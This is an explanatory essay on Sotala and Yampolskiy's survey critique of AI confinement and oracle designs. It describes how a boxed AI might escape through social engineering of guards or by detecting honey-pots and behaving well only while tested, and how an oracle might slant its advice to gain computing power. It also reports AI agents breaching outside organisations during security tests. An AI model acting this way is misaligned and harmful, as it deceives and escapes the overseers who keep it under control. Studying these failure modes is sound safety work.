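# Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey critique of AI boxing

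## What the survey is and how it sorts the proposals

AI boxing, or confinement, means keeping an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a specific environment and limiting its access to the outside world. An AGI performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones; a chess program does not qualify because it handles only one domain. Boxing is one of many ideas for keeping an AGI from doing harm. In the early 2010s Kaj Sotala, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to review all of these ideas together. Their survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* in 2015. It runs to 33 pages and cites more than 300 works.

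Sotala and Yampolskiy list AI boxing, or confinement, among the most promising proposals for the medium term. They also say that it does not solve the problem of AGI risk, because it does not stop other people from building unsafe AGIs or guarantee the safety of a sufficiently intelligent one.

### Why the authors expect a risk

Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. They acknowledge that people might use AGIs as weapons, but they focus on AGIs that behave harmfully even though their owners meant well.

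Sotala and Yampolskiy first argue that AGIs could gain power either gradually or suddenly. Firms and armies automate work because machines do it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors, and an AGI that could learn almost any job without re-engineering would make it profitable to automate nearly all of them. People would hand over more and more decisions and find the AGIs increasingly hard to replace, even if these had started out as obedient tools. The change could be sudden because, by the time someone writes the software, there may already be enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies. AGIs on fast hardware could also design even faster hardware. Or an AGI could build a smarter AGI, which builds a smarter one again, until the process yields a superintelligent AGI, one far more intelligent than any human. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AGI could be dangerous before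 reaching that level, because the ability to copy itself, or merely to think twice as fast as a person, is already an advantage.

An AGI that was merely indifferent to human values could do enormous harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy rely here on Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. Agents with very different goals would then all tend to acquire resources, copy themselves and break into other machines without regard for anyone's safety.

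The obvious remedy is to give the AGI human values, but nobody knows how to write those down. A machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains to make their preferences easy to satisfy. Even getting most of the values right may not be enough. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, an AGI with every human value except novelty fills the solar system with minds that keep repeating one excellent experience.

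Sotala and Yampolskiy call an AGI safe if it respects basic values that nearly everybody shares, which means that it should not destroy humanity or forcibly reprogram people's brains. This standard is modest, but they also require any response to the risk to include a mechanism that makes most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm. A laboratory with an excellent box does not meet this requirement on its own, because the box contains only that laboratory's AGI.

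The survey also distinguishes hard takeoffs from soft ones by how much time people would have to respond. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, while a soft takeoff is slow enough for people to keep intervening. Sotala and Yampolskiy took the terms from Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, who had put the limit for a hard takeoff at months. They lengthened it because even a few years might be too little time for society to react. The extra time in a soft takeoff makes control easier, but many AGIs spread through the economy may be harder to contain than one.

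A soft takeoff can also turn into a hard one. Suppose that human work is the bottleneck in AGI development. Cutting the human share from all of the work to half of it at most doubles the pace, which looks harmless, while cutting it to one per cent makes the pace about a hundred times the original. (The authors put the step from half to one per cent at "ninety-nine times faster". On Amdahl's law, the rule about bottlenecks that they invoke, that step alone gives a factor of fifty. The point survives the correction.)

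Several writers in the survey reject the argument. Some think AGI is remote, and Drew McDermott objected that there are no good examples of algorithms that can be improved indefinitely. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that anyone who wants to ignore the risk altogether must be confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it would bring no major risk, that almost no useful work can be done yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They claim little about timing. The experts they cite expected AGI within twenty to one hundred years, but Sotala and Yampolskiy note that experts have been terrible at predicting it, and they take this as a reason for wider error bars in both directions.

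The assumption that an AGI would be an agent with a goal is also open to doubt. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report Eric Drexler's view that an AGI need not be an agent that plans towards a goal. If he is right, the reasoning taken from Omohundro and Bostrom is much weaker, and a machine that only answers questions looks more promising.

### The three classes of response

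Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals by where the safeguard sits: in society, around the machine or inside it.

Societal proposals concern what governments, researchers and the public should do. They range from doing nothing to giving up the technology. The options in between are fitting AGIs into existing law and markets, regulating research, and enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up.

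An external constraint is a restriction that people impose on an AGI from outside to limit the damage it can do. The main one is confinement, or boxing, and Sotala and Yampolskiy list several forms of it, such as asking the AGI only certain kinds of question or running it inside a virtual world. The only other one is AGI enforcement, in which other AGIs act as guards. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that this works only if most of the guards already have sound values, and conclude that it is really a way of implementing internal constraints. That leaves confinement as the only independent external constraint, so when they judge external constraints in general, as they do more than once, they are in effect judging confinement.

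Internal constraints are features of the AGI's own design or motivation, and they are of two kinds. Some are meant to make the AGI itself safe. Of these, Sotala and Yampolskiy rate value learning most highly, which means designing an AGI to infer what humans value and act on it, instead of giving it a fixed list of goals. An AGI would need something like this before anyone could trust it as a free-acting AGI, one that acts in the world without a person approving each step. Other features leave the AGI's values no safer and only make it easier to control from outside. Sotala and Yampolskiy call these motivational weaknesses. Examples include caring very little about the distant future and being completely satisfied by a small reward.

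Sotala and Yampolskiy also class Oracle AI, a hypothetical AGI that only answers questions, as an internal constraint. This is the least obvious decision in their scheme, because to most readers an Oracle AI will sound like a boxed AGI that can exchange messages. The literature often treats the two together, as in *Thinking Inside the Box: Controlling and Using an Oracle AI*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that the survey cites on both topics.

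One reason to separate boxes from oracles is that they can fail differently. A box is supposed to hold an AGI regardless of what the AGI wants, so it fails when the AGI gets something past the barrier. An oracle is supposed to be built so that it only answers questions, but it can still do harm through bad advice without getting out.

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses separately, but they judge them in much the same way. They say that confinement has value as "a first line of defense" but that relying on it alone is risky. Oracle AIs, "much like" external constraints, could be "a useful stepping stone" but are not a solution by themselves. They find motivational weaknesses "comparable to external constraints", worth studying but "not something to rely on exclusively". In their conclusion, they describe the limits of external constraints and then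 say that much the same is true of Oracle AI. They in effect treat all three as versions of one idea, a limited AGI under human control, and their objections to one mostly apply to the others.

### How the authors reach their judgements

The survey summarises each group of proposals, along with other writers' objections, and closes each group with a short passage headed "our view". Its critique of boxing is spread across five places. The introduction to external constraints (section 4) gives the general doubts, and the "our view" on confinement (4.1.5) gives the specific verdict. The section on Oracle AI (5.1) contains most of the social argument, including the pressure on owners to release what they have confined, and section 4 refers readers to it. The section on motivational weaknesses (5.6) adds a qualification about arms races, and the conclusion (6) brings these points together.

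Most of the technical objections to boxing come from other people, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the statistician I. J. Good, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report them without testing them. Their own contribution is their assessment, which takes up a few paragraphs in all. They describe the paper as a map of the field and a starting point for further research, and say that they do not have final answers. When Sotala announced the draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, he wrote that it was not meant to be a strongly argumentative paper, and that its comments came from an "SI-ish point of view". SI was the Singularity Institute, MIRI's name at the time. The institute had long worked on building safe motives into AGI, so it was likely to be more critical of boxing than of value learning.

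Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey, had a stake in confinement. He wrote the formal definition of the confinement problem that the survey reviews, and he proposed limiting conversation with a boxed AGI to "safe questions". His agreement that confinement alone is a risky strategy gives that judgement some credibility it would not have had from Sotala alone.

### Versions and reception

The text is older than the journal article's date suggests. Sotala announced a draft on the discussion forum Less Wrong on 16 November 2012 (GreaterWrong 2012), and it stayed open for comments for a week. The draft had a third author, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. The three hoped to publish it in a sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, an essay collection Springer had published that year.

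It came out instead in 2013 as a technical report. Muehlhauser was no longer an author, but the later article thanks him for "extensive assistance throughout the writing process". MIRI published the report itself because it was too long for a journal. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a post on his own site with the same title as the report, Sotala called the report the paper he was proudest of and the first comprehensive survey of the field. He gave its length as 82 pages, with over 250 references, and said he had done "the vast majority" of the writing.

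The report appeared in a special issue of *Physica Scripta* that grew out of a March 2014 meeting on emerging technologies held by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014) lists Yampolskiy among the lecturers, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thank Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, for organising the event that led to formal publication. Häggström had already reviewed the report on his blog. In *Sotala och Yampolskiy om katastrofala AI-scenarier* (2013), he called it extremely well researched and compulsory reading for AI researchers and for anyone seriously interested in the large questions about the future. The journal received the manuscript on 15 April 2014 and put the article online on 19 December, in a volume dated 2015, so some writers cite it as 2014 and others as 2015. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Corrigendum*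 (2015), of 21 May, corrects entries in the reference list and does not change the argument.

Sotala and Yampolskiy had little time to update the text between the report and the article. Its figures for the fastest supercomputers date from November 2012, the month of the draft. More seriously, the article doesn't properly take into account Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses many of the same proposals and soon became the best-known treatment of the subject. In a footnote, they call the book important and explain that it appeared after they had written the paper and that the publication schedule left no time to address it properly. Their critique of boxing therefore responds to the literature up to about 2013.

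*The Technological Singularity* (Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a Springer volume with Yampolskiy among its editors, contains another version of the material, split into two chapters. The argument for risk became chapter 2, "Risks of the Journey to the Singularity", and the review of proposals became chapter 3. The authors added some newer ideas, such as agents that act only as their overseers would approve, but still classed confinement as an external constraint and Oracle AI as an internal one. They also kept confinement on the short-term list.

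By then the survey's role as the standard overview was passing to others. In a review published in the proceedings of IJCAI, a leading AI conference, Everitt and colleagues cite it as the earlier "extensive survey" of AGI safety, but say the field has grown significantly since and point readers to their own paper and several recent research agendas for newer references. Attention had also moved away from confinement. Their list of problems that recur across those agendas includes getting the goals right, keeping an AGI willing to accept correction, and making its decisions intelligible, but it has no entry for confinement. The closest item is a line under security about sandboxed AGI, where the sandbox protects the AGI from attackers.

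## Why confinement may not hold a more intelligent system

Yampolskiy took the idea of confinement from computer security, where the confinement problem is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe his version for AGI as keeping the system in an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation. The owners have to authorise some communication, because otherwise they could not observe the AGI and would gain nothing from having built it. Any box is therefore a compromise between preventing leaks and keeping the AGI useful. The case against boxing is that a sufficiently intelligent AGI could exploit whatever communication the box allows.

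### Four ways to run a box

Yampolskiy's own proposal restricts what people ask the AGI. He ranked levels of communication from unrestricted to none and recommended one in the middle, at which people ask only "safe questions", meaning those a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. His example is a researcher who has two possible cures for cancer and asks which to pursue first. Yampolskiy argues that the researcher could in principle have found the better treatment alone, so the AGI speeds up the process without changing the final outcome. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat this reasoning without objecting to it.

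The order in which an AGI recommends testing two treatments can change the outcome. If each treatment takes five years to test and only one works, recommending the other one first delays the cure by five years, and people die in the meantime. The money may also run out after the first failure, or the first treatment may work well enough that nobody ever tests the second, which was better. The order doesn't affect the outcome only if the researcher is certain to test both and nothing depends on when he finishes, in which case he had no reason to ask the AGI which to test first.

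The restriction limits the harm from any one answer. The AGI cannot propose a third treatment, so the worst it can do is pick the worse of two that the researcher already thought reasonable. This protection weakens as the answers add up. Each choice between two options carries one bit, so *n* choices can select among as many as 2ⁿ courses of action, or more than a billion for thirty choices. Each step may look harmless to the person taking it, even if only the AGI can predict where the sequence leads.

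Chalmers instead discussed a "leakproof singularity", in which the AGI lives in an isolated simulation whose inhabitants cannot influence the outside world. People watch it there and release it only if it proves safe. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, similarly proposed testing AGI designs in simulations that model the real environment. But Chalmers himself pointed out that watching the simulation already lets information out, and that this information affects the people who watch. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered nesting virtual worlds, so that an AGI that broke out of one would still be inside the next, but concluded that the approach was not very promising.

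An AGI in a simulation would be less likely to manipulate humans if it did not know they existed, but Sotala and Yampolskiy note that it could do far fewer useful jobs. A realistic simulation avoids that problem by letting the AGI learn about people, but it also gives an AGI that suspects it is being tested a reason to behave well until the test is over.

Resetting means wiping the AGI's memory, for example after each job, so that it cannot build on what it learned before. Its owners also lose the benefit of that learning. Armstrong and his co-authors said that an AGI could get around resets in many ways and that the method suits only certain kinds of system. Good warned that a superhuman AGI might be smart enough to prevent a reset or shutdown, for example by manipulating people.

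The last group of methods, which the survey calls checks and balances, is meant to detect misbehavior. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested mixing test questions with known answers among the real ones, leaving "honey-pots" (tempting resources that the AGI has orders not to touch), and giving the same problem to several different AGIs and comparing their answers. Sotala and Yampolskiy report no objection to these checks, but a test question or a honey-pot works only while the AGI cannot tell it from the real thing, and an AGI much cleverer than the people who set the trap is the most likely to see the difference. Agreement between several AGIs is also weaker evidence than it looks, since similar systems may share a mistake or a motive.

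### From leakage to manipulation

The main argument against confinement has three premises:

1. A box is useful only if information gets out of it.
2. That information reaches people who can act on it.
3. A far more intelligent system could choose its outputs so that those people end up serving its ends.

Any useful box probably lets some information out, but the amount can vary enormously. An AGI could supply mathematical proofs for an ordinary program to check, so that people learn little more than that certain theorems are true. A laboratory can also decide who reads the AGI's output and limit what those readers can do, for example by not letting them open the box. This offers only limited protection, because a reader can do harm without opening the box, for instance by building a machine the AGI designed.

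The argument depends mainly on the claim about choosing outputs. This claim assumes that the AGI has ends of its own, that it knows enough about people to predict their reactions, and that some output available to it would work. As evidence for the last assumption, the survey cites both Chalmers and Armstrong et al., who thought that an AGI with knowledge of human psychology could launch "social engineering attacks", tricking or persuading people into helping it. They describe a possibility, so concluding that boxes will fail requires the further claim that the AGI would probably succeed.

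The 2013 report also mentioned a "simulation argument attack", which is missing from the journal text. In the best-known version, the boxed AGI tells its guard that it is running many exact copies of him and will make them suffer unless he lets it out, so he has to wonder whether he is one of the copies. Leaving this out does little to weaken the argument that confinement may fail, because it is one exotic example of manipulation, and a guard who has decided in advance to ignore threats can ignore this one.

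Sotala and Yampolskiy's second argument does not depend on the AGI manipulating anyone. People might come to rely on a confined AGI so much that they could no longer reset or modify it. For example, a chain of hospitals might let a boxed AGI plan its operations until, after a few years, nobody else knows how to do it. Patients would then die if the AGI were switched off, so the managers would hesitate even if they suspected a fault. A better box would not prevent this. It could happen even with a system that is no more intelligent than its guards and does not try to escape, which makes this the stronger of the two arguments.

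### The claimed consensus

Sotala and Yampolskiy write that the consensus "seems to be" that external constraints might buy time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. They cite six works: a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, one work each by Chalmers, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and two by Yudkowsky, whose institute was also Sotala's. All seven writers took superintelligence seriously enough to write about it, and they argue from theory because nobody had a superintelligence to test.

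The survey's wording also becomes stronger between one sentence and the next. Sotala and Yampolskiy first report that several authors have argued such constraints are "unlikely to work" against AGIs far more intelligent than people, but in the next sentence the constraints are "useless". Their own verdict on confinement is more cautious. They write of its "limited ability" to deal with AGIs more intelligent than us, and the six works don't support a stronger claim.

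The closest thing to an experiment at the time was a role-play that Yudkowsky described in 2002. He played a boxed AI over a text channel and persuaded people to let him out, though they had intended to refuse. There were only a few conversations and he kept them private, so they don't show how often a guard would yield. But they do make it harder to believe that a firm intention to refuse is enough to keep an AI confined.

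Greater intelligence, however, does not guarantee that a winning message exists. In chess, a player with only a king left cannot checkmate his opponent, however brilliant he is. An AGI may be in the same position if its guard reads one short answer a day and has no key to the box. But the AGI does not need a single message that works on everyone. It may have years to try messages on several readers, and it may want something much smaller than release. Whether it can succeed depends on how much a given channel lets one party influence another, so general arguments about intelligence cannot settle the question. Researchers can measure that influence, at least for existing AI systems.

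### The evidence of 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the issues, had been paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

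Debaters coached against the AI that had beaten them still trailed it by 4.1 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away any part of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

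The most important result for boxing came from slowing the AI down. Normally it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to produce 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, and the claims' accuracy seemed to matter little, since people could hardly tell the false ones from the true.

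A laboratory can easily limit a boxed system to fifty words every minute and a half, and here that limit removed the AI's whole advantage over the best humans. This is more encouraging for confinement than the study's title suggests, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and an AGI under the same limit would be much less useful. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting before acting on an AGI's advice might therefore protect a guard, although a guard would talk to it every day and these people mostly had a few short conversations.

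The participants in these experiments were not guarding anything. They had not been told to resist, did not know whether they were talking to a machine, and had nothing at stake beyond an opinion or, at most, a pound. The systems had been told to persuade them and were not superintelligent. The experiments make it unwise to rely on guards to win the argument, but they do not show whether a guard who refuses to argue would give way.

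In the same summer, test environments failed in practice. OpenAI found in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

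Anthropic attributes its incident to a faulty set-up, in which the barrier was not where the operators thought it was. OpenAI's agents were evidently good at breaking into computers, and that skill played a part, but they were not far more intelligent than their keepers either. The incidents therefore cannot confirm that a superintelligence would defeat a well-built box. They still count against boxing, because they show that experienced laboratories build faulty boxes and that a system well short of superintelligence can do damage through the fault, a problem the six theoretical works hardly needed to consider.

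### The argument from computability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, tried to settle the question by mathematics. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Their proof shows that an algorithm for detecting harm would solve this problem, and goes as follows:

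1. Suppose that there is a perfect checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which always finds out whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* with any input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. Running *T* harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm does harm if *T* stops, and only then.
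4. Applied to HaltHarm, the perfect checker would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since no algorithm can do that for every *T*, there is no perfect checker.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then mean checking every possible program.

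The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues is narrower than their paper's title suggests, because it concerns whether people can verify that an AI is safe and doesn't address how secure a box can be. They call a machine "containable" if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act when there isn't. A sealed box that blocks everything fails this definition, although it may be perfectly secure. They begin by supposing that people have contained the AI perfectly, then ask whether experts could verify that it is safe to let out.

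The result also concerns the worst case. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but does not establish how often a good checker would be wrong about the programs that laboratories actually build. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, declared containment impossible in principle. The journal version uses the term "total containment" and acknowledges that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though not zero. A small error rate is still worrying when an error could be catastrophic, but it does not make containment impossible. The publicity was less careful. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* quotes co-author Iyad Rahwan as saying that the containment algorithm is in effect "unusable".

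The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected a month after the article came out. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can predict what a particular program will do, especially if they wrote it to be predictable, and they could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that formal verification, which proves that software behaves correctly, works only for very restricted programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that their theorem does not support. CSER grants that a program may be predictable in principle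 yet too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

No test can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mathematics to show that builders can still guarantee alignment by assembling systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. The paper also proposes requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. If this is right, assurance has to come from how a system is built, not from inspecting it afterwards, which is close to what Sotala and Yampolskiy mean by an internal constraint. It is unclear whether anyone could build an AGI from operations proved to be aligned.

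Yampolskiy has taken the pessimistic side. Alfonseca and colleagues quote him as writing in 2012 that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he went further and argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means. The word "fully" matters here, as "total" did above, because a laboratory may lack full control and still prevent most of the harm.

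### AGIs as guards

If people are not clever enough to guard an AGI, another AGI might be. Armstrong proposed a chain in which humans check an AGI slightly above their own level, that AGI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. He admitted that the chain could break in several places, for instance if a system misjudges the smarter one above it. The chain also needs a trustworthy AGI at the bottom, which may be no easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy suspect that the chain replaces one hard problem with a harder version involving many systems.

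J. Storrs Hall expected a great variety of AGIs, in which those designed to be moral would keep the unsafe ones in check. Goertzel proposed a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would police one another. The guards would then be about as intelligent as the AGIs they police, and might notice a dangerous one sooner than humans would. But this protects only against occasional failures. If most of the AGIs share a flaw in their programming, they might unite against humans instead of against the offender. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore regard AGI enforcement as a form of internal constraint. They add that even if the guards were sound, a network of AGIs a hundred times more intelligent than any network of humans might still meet a more sophisticated AGI that could overcome it.

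## Why a confined system or an oracle may not stay one

A technically perfect box protects people only while its owner keeps the AGI inside and its users judge the AGI's answers for themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that either condition would last. They make most of this argument about Oracle AI, but it applies equally to a boxed AGI.

### Why answering is hard to separate from acting

Sotala and Yampolskiy follow Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in warning that "take no actions" may be surprisingly tricky to define. An oracle has to use processors and electricity to produce an answer, and people ask it questions so that the answers can guide what they do. A rule against affecting the world would therefore forbid answering, and anyone writing a looser rule would have to specify exactly which effects to allow.

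Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, raised this difficulty with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a phone call and emails that the two edited for publication (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn worried that an oracle might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to work out or check an answer. To test designs that seem safe, he proposed asking what the oracle would do with a really hard question, such as the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP, and what mechanism would keep its calculation free of harmful side effects.

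An oracle that only answers questions could still give biased advice. Sotala and Yampolskiy offer two examples. An oracle that wants to answer accurately would benefit from more computing power, so it might slant its answers to get people to provide it, giving some worse answers now so that it can give better ones later. It might, for instance, exaggerate the case for data centres when asked how a government should spend its budget. An oracle that wants to answer as many questions as possible, as fast as possible, might manipulate people into asking very easy ones. Gwern adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an oracle could make its predictions come true more easily by simplifying or controlling the world it has to predict.

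These examples assume that the oracle cares about future questions. If it cared only about the present one, it would have no reason to give a worse answer now so that it could give better ones later. Tallinn's test would still be a problem for it, because a single hard question is reason enough to want more hardware.

### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky wanted to remove the goals altogether. His model was Google Maps, which shows the driver a route but leaves him free to ignore it or change the destination. The program he sketched for Tallinn goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes by what the user asked for, displays the best action and then stops. He repeated the idea for a wider audience in his critique of Sotala's institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Sotala and Yampolskiy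 call such a system a "tool-Oracle AI".

Tallinn replied that a trivial "master" program could turn this tool into an agent. The program would ask for the best action, carry it out and ask again. In his example, the program keeps asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add. But he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to let Google Maps drive the car, and he was more worried that someone would use the tool to take over the world.

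Sotala and Yampolskiy side with Tallinn. Their main objection to every kind of Oracle AI is that people could turn it into a free-acting AGI relatively easily, and many would have an incentive to. They also cite Yudkowsky's objection that an oracle might choose a plan beyond human comprehension, in which case seeing the plan before carrying it out wouldn't help the user much.

The claim that conversion is easy has held up well. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, points to Auto-GPT as evidence that people can turn language models with little or no agency into systems that pursue goals. Auto-GPT, a free program from 2023, was essentially Tallinn's loop. It took a goal from the user, prompted a language model for the next step, carried out that step and fed the result back to the model. It was unreliable, but building it did not require a new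 model.

An oracle is still less dangerous than an agent. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, and Sotala and Yampolskiy agree that they are safer as long as they remain pure oracles. Their safety therefore depends on whether their owners would keep them that way.

### Why owners would let the system act

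The most ordinary reason to release an AGI is that it is more useful when it can act freely. An owner who has to approve every step slows the AGI down, and in some fields a slow system is worthless. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Even investors with longer horizons gain by acting before their competitors, so Sotala and Yampolskiy expect financial firms to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, with little chance for anyone to vet the decisions.

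Their other example is military. They cite a Human Rights Watch report on defence systems that shoot down incoming rockets and give the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They add that the US military wanted to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where the person supervises and can intervene. They expect autonomous systems to dominate any broad field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need for speed. Once one side has handed over control, the other may have little choice but to do the same.

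This argument doesn't apply to every use of an AGI. A laboratory that asks for a new drug can wait a week while chemists study the proposal, since the trials will take years anyway. But if confinement has to be universal, as Sotala and Yampolskiy say, the argument still holds if people in some important fields can't wait.

The risk of an expensive accident might deter owners from giving an AI autonomy. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, thinks it would deter established companies more than start-ups, which have a reason to gamble on autonomous AI to overtake them. He also notes that other firms went on trusting algorithms with enormous sums after a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

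A desperate owner may also gamble by releasing an AGI, a point Sotala and Yampolskiy take from the economist James Miller. Suppose a dying man has a 1% chance of recovery, and a dangerous AGI has a 5% chance of saving him but would otherwise kill everyone. If he cares only about his own survival, he should release it. The same reasoning applies to a government losing a war. Finally, some designers may free an AGI on moral or aesthetic grounds, because they think an advanced mind ought to have more freedom. Sotala suggests that a designer might come to see the AGI as something like his child, even if he knew it could not suffer.

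Sotala developed this list in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), a chapter in a book that Yampolskiy edited. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes would be enough for disaster, so blocking one does not make people safe. His summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), gives five reasons people might voluntarily release an AI. Three (economic benefit or competition, ethics, and desperation) were already in the survey. The other two are criminal or terrorist purposes and confidence that the AI is safe, either because it seems too weak to do harm or because its values seem right.

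Confidence is probably the most important addition, because it can lead to a release without malice or recklessness. A careful laboratory that has tested its system for a year and found nothing wrong may release it in good faith, and if the tests missed something, the result is the same as if the laboratory had been careless. But a long list of reasons doesn't by itself make release likely. If each of the five had a 2% chance of leading to a release, the chance that at least one did would be 10% at most. The argument depends on at least one reason being strong, and the commercial one is the best candidate.

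### How advice becomes authority

An owner can also keep an AGI confined but still lose control of the decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy's example is APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors on treatment. In 1992, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn warned that as doctors came to trust APACHE, they might start to act on its recommendations automatically and find it difficult to challenge them, until the system in effect dictated clinical decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not claim that this happened.

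Fear of blame would also encourage people to follow an AGI's advice. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observed that officials often follow procedure to the letter so that nobody can blame them for bad judgement. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that following an AGI would protect them even better. A doctor who thinks she is more likely than the system to be right about a patient may still obey it, because if she overrules it and the patient dies, she has to defend her decision. If she obeys and the patient dies, she has only done what everyone does.

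Soldiers face a similar situation with robots that detect snipers and point at them. Once the soldiers trust the robot enough to fire wherever it points, they are in effect carrying out its orders. Sotala and Yampolskiy remark that the soldiers' role is then a formality, and that giving the robot its own gun would only remove it.

Sotala calls the general case "confined but effectively in control". He imagines a company whose AI officially only gives advice but has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. In one of his scenarios, such an AI stays confined, but Google lets it guide company strategy and takes increasingly questionable steps to gain power, while code the AI wrote quietly sabotages other people's AI projects.

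Deference can be sensible. If a system chooses treatments better than doctors do, patients are better off when the doctors follow its advice, and a hospital can still send a random sample of cases to independent specialists to check its advice. The danger is errors that such checks would miss. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that even a purely advisory AGI must be explicitly designed not to give advice that goes against human values. This removes much of an oracle's appeal, which was that its builders could put off the problem of human values.

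### Every project would have to comply

Each of these pressures acts on a single owner. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that confinement would solve the problem in general only if every successful AGI project adopted it, at least until someone had developed safe AGIs.

As an illustration, suppose that 20 projects succeed and that each independently confines its AGI with a probability of 0.95. The chance that all of them do is

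0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%, although each project on its own is very likely to comply. For a 90% chance that all 20 comply, each would have to do so with a probability of about 99.5%.

The result depends heavily on requiring all 20 to comply. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least 18 comply is about 92%. Sotala and Yampolskiy's general standard is that a response must cover "most" AGIs, perhaps nearly all. Which standard is right depends on how much damage one or two free AGIs could do. In a hard takeoff a single exception might be fatal, while in a soft one the other projects and governments would have time to respond. In his 2018 chapter, Sotala argues that an AGI with one crucial ability, such as biological or cyber warfare, could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent, which makes the stricter standard more plausible.

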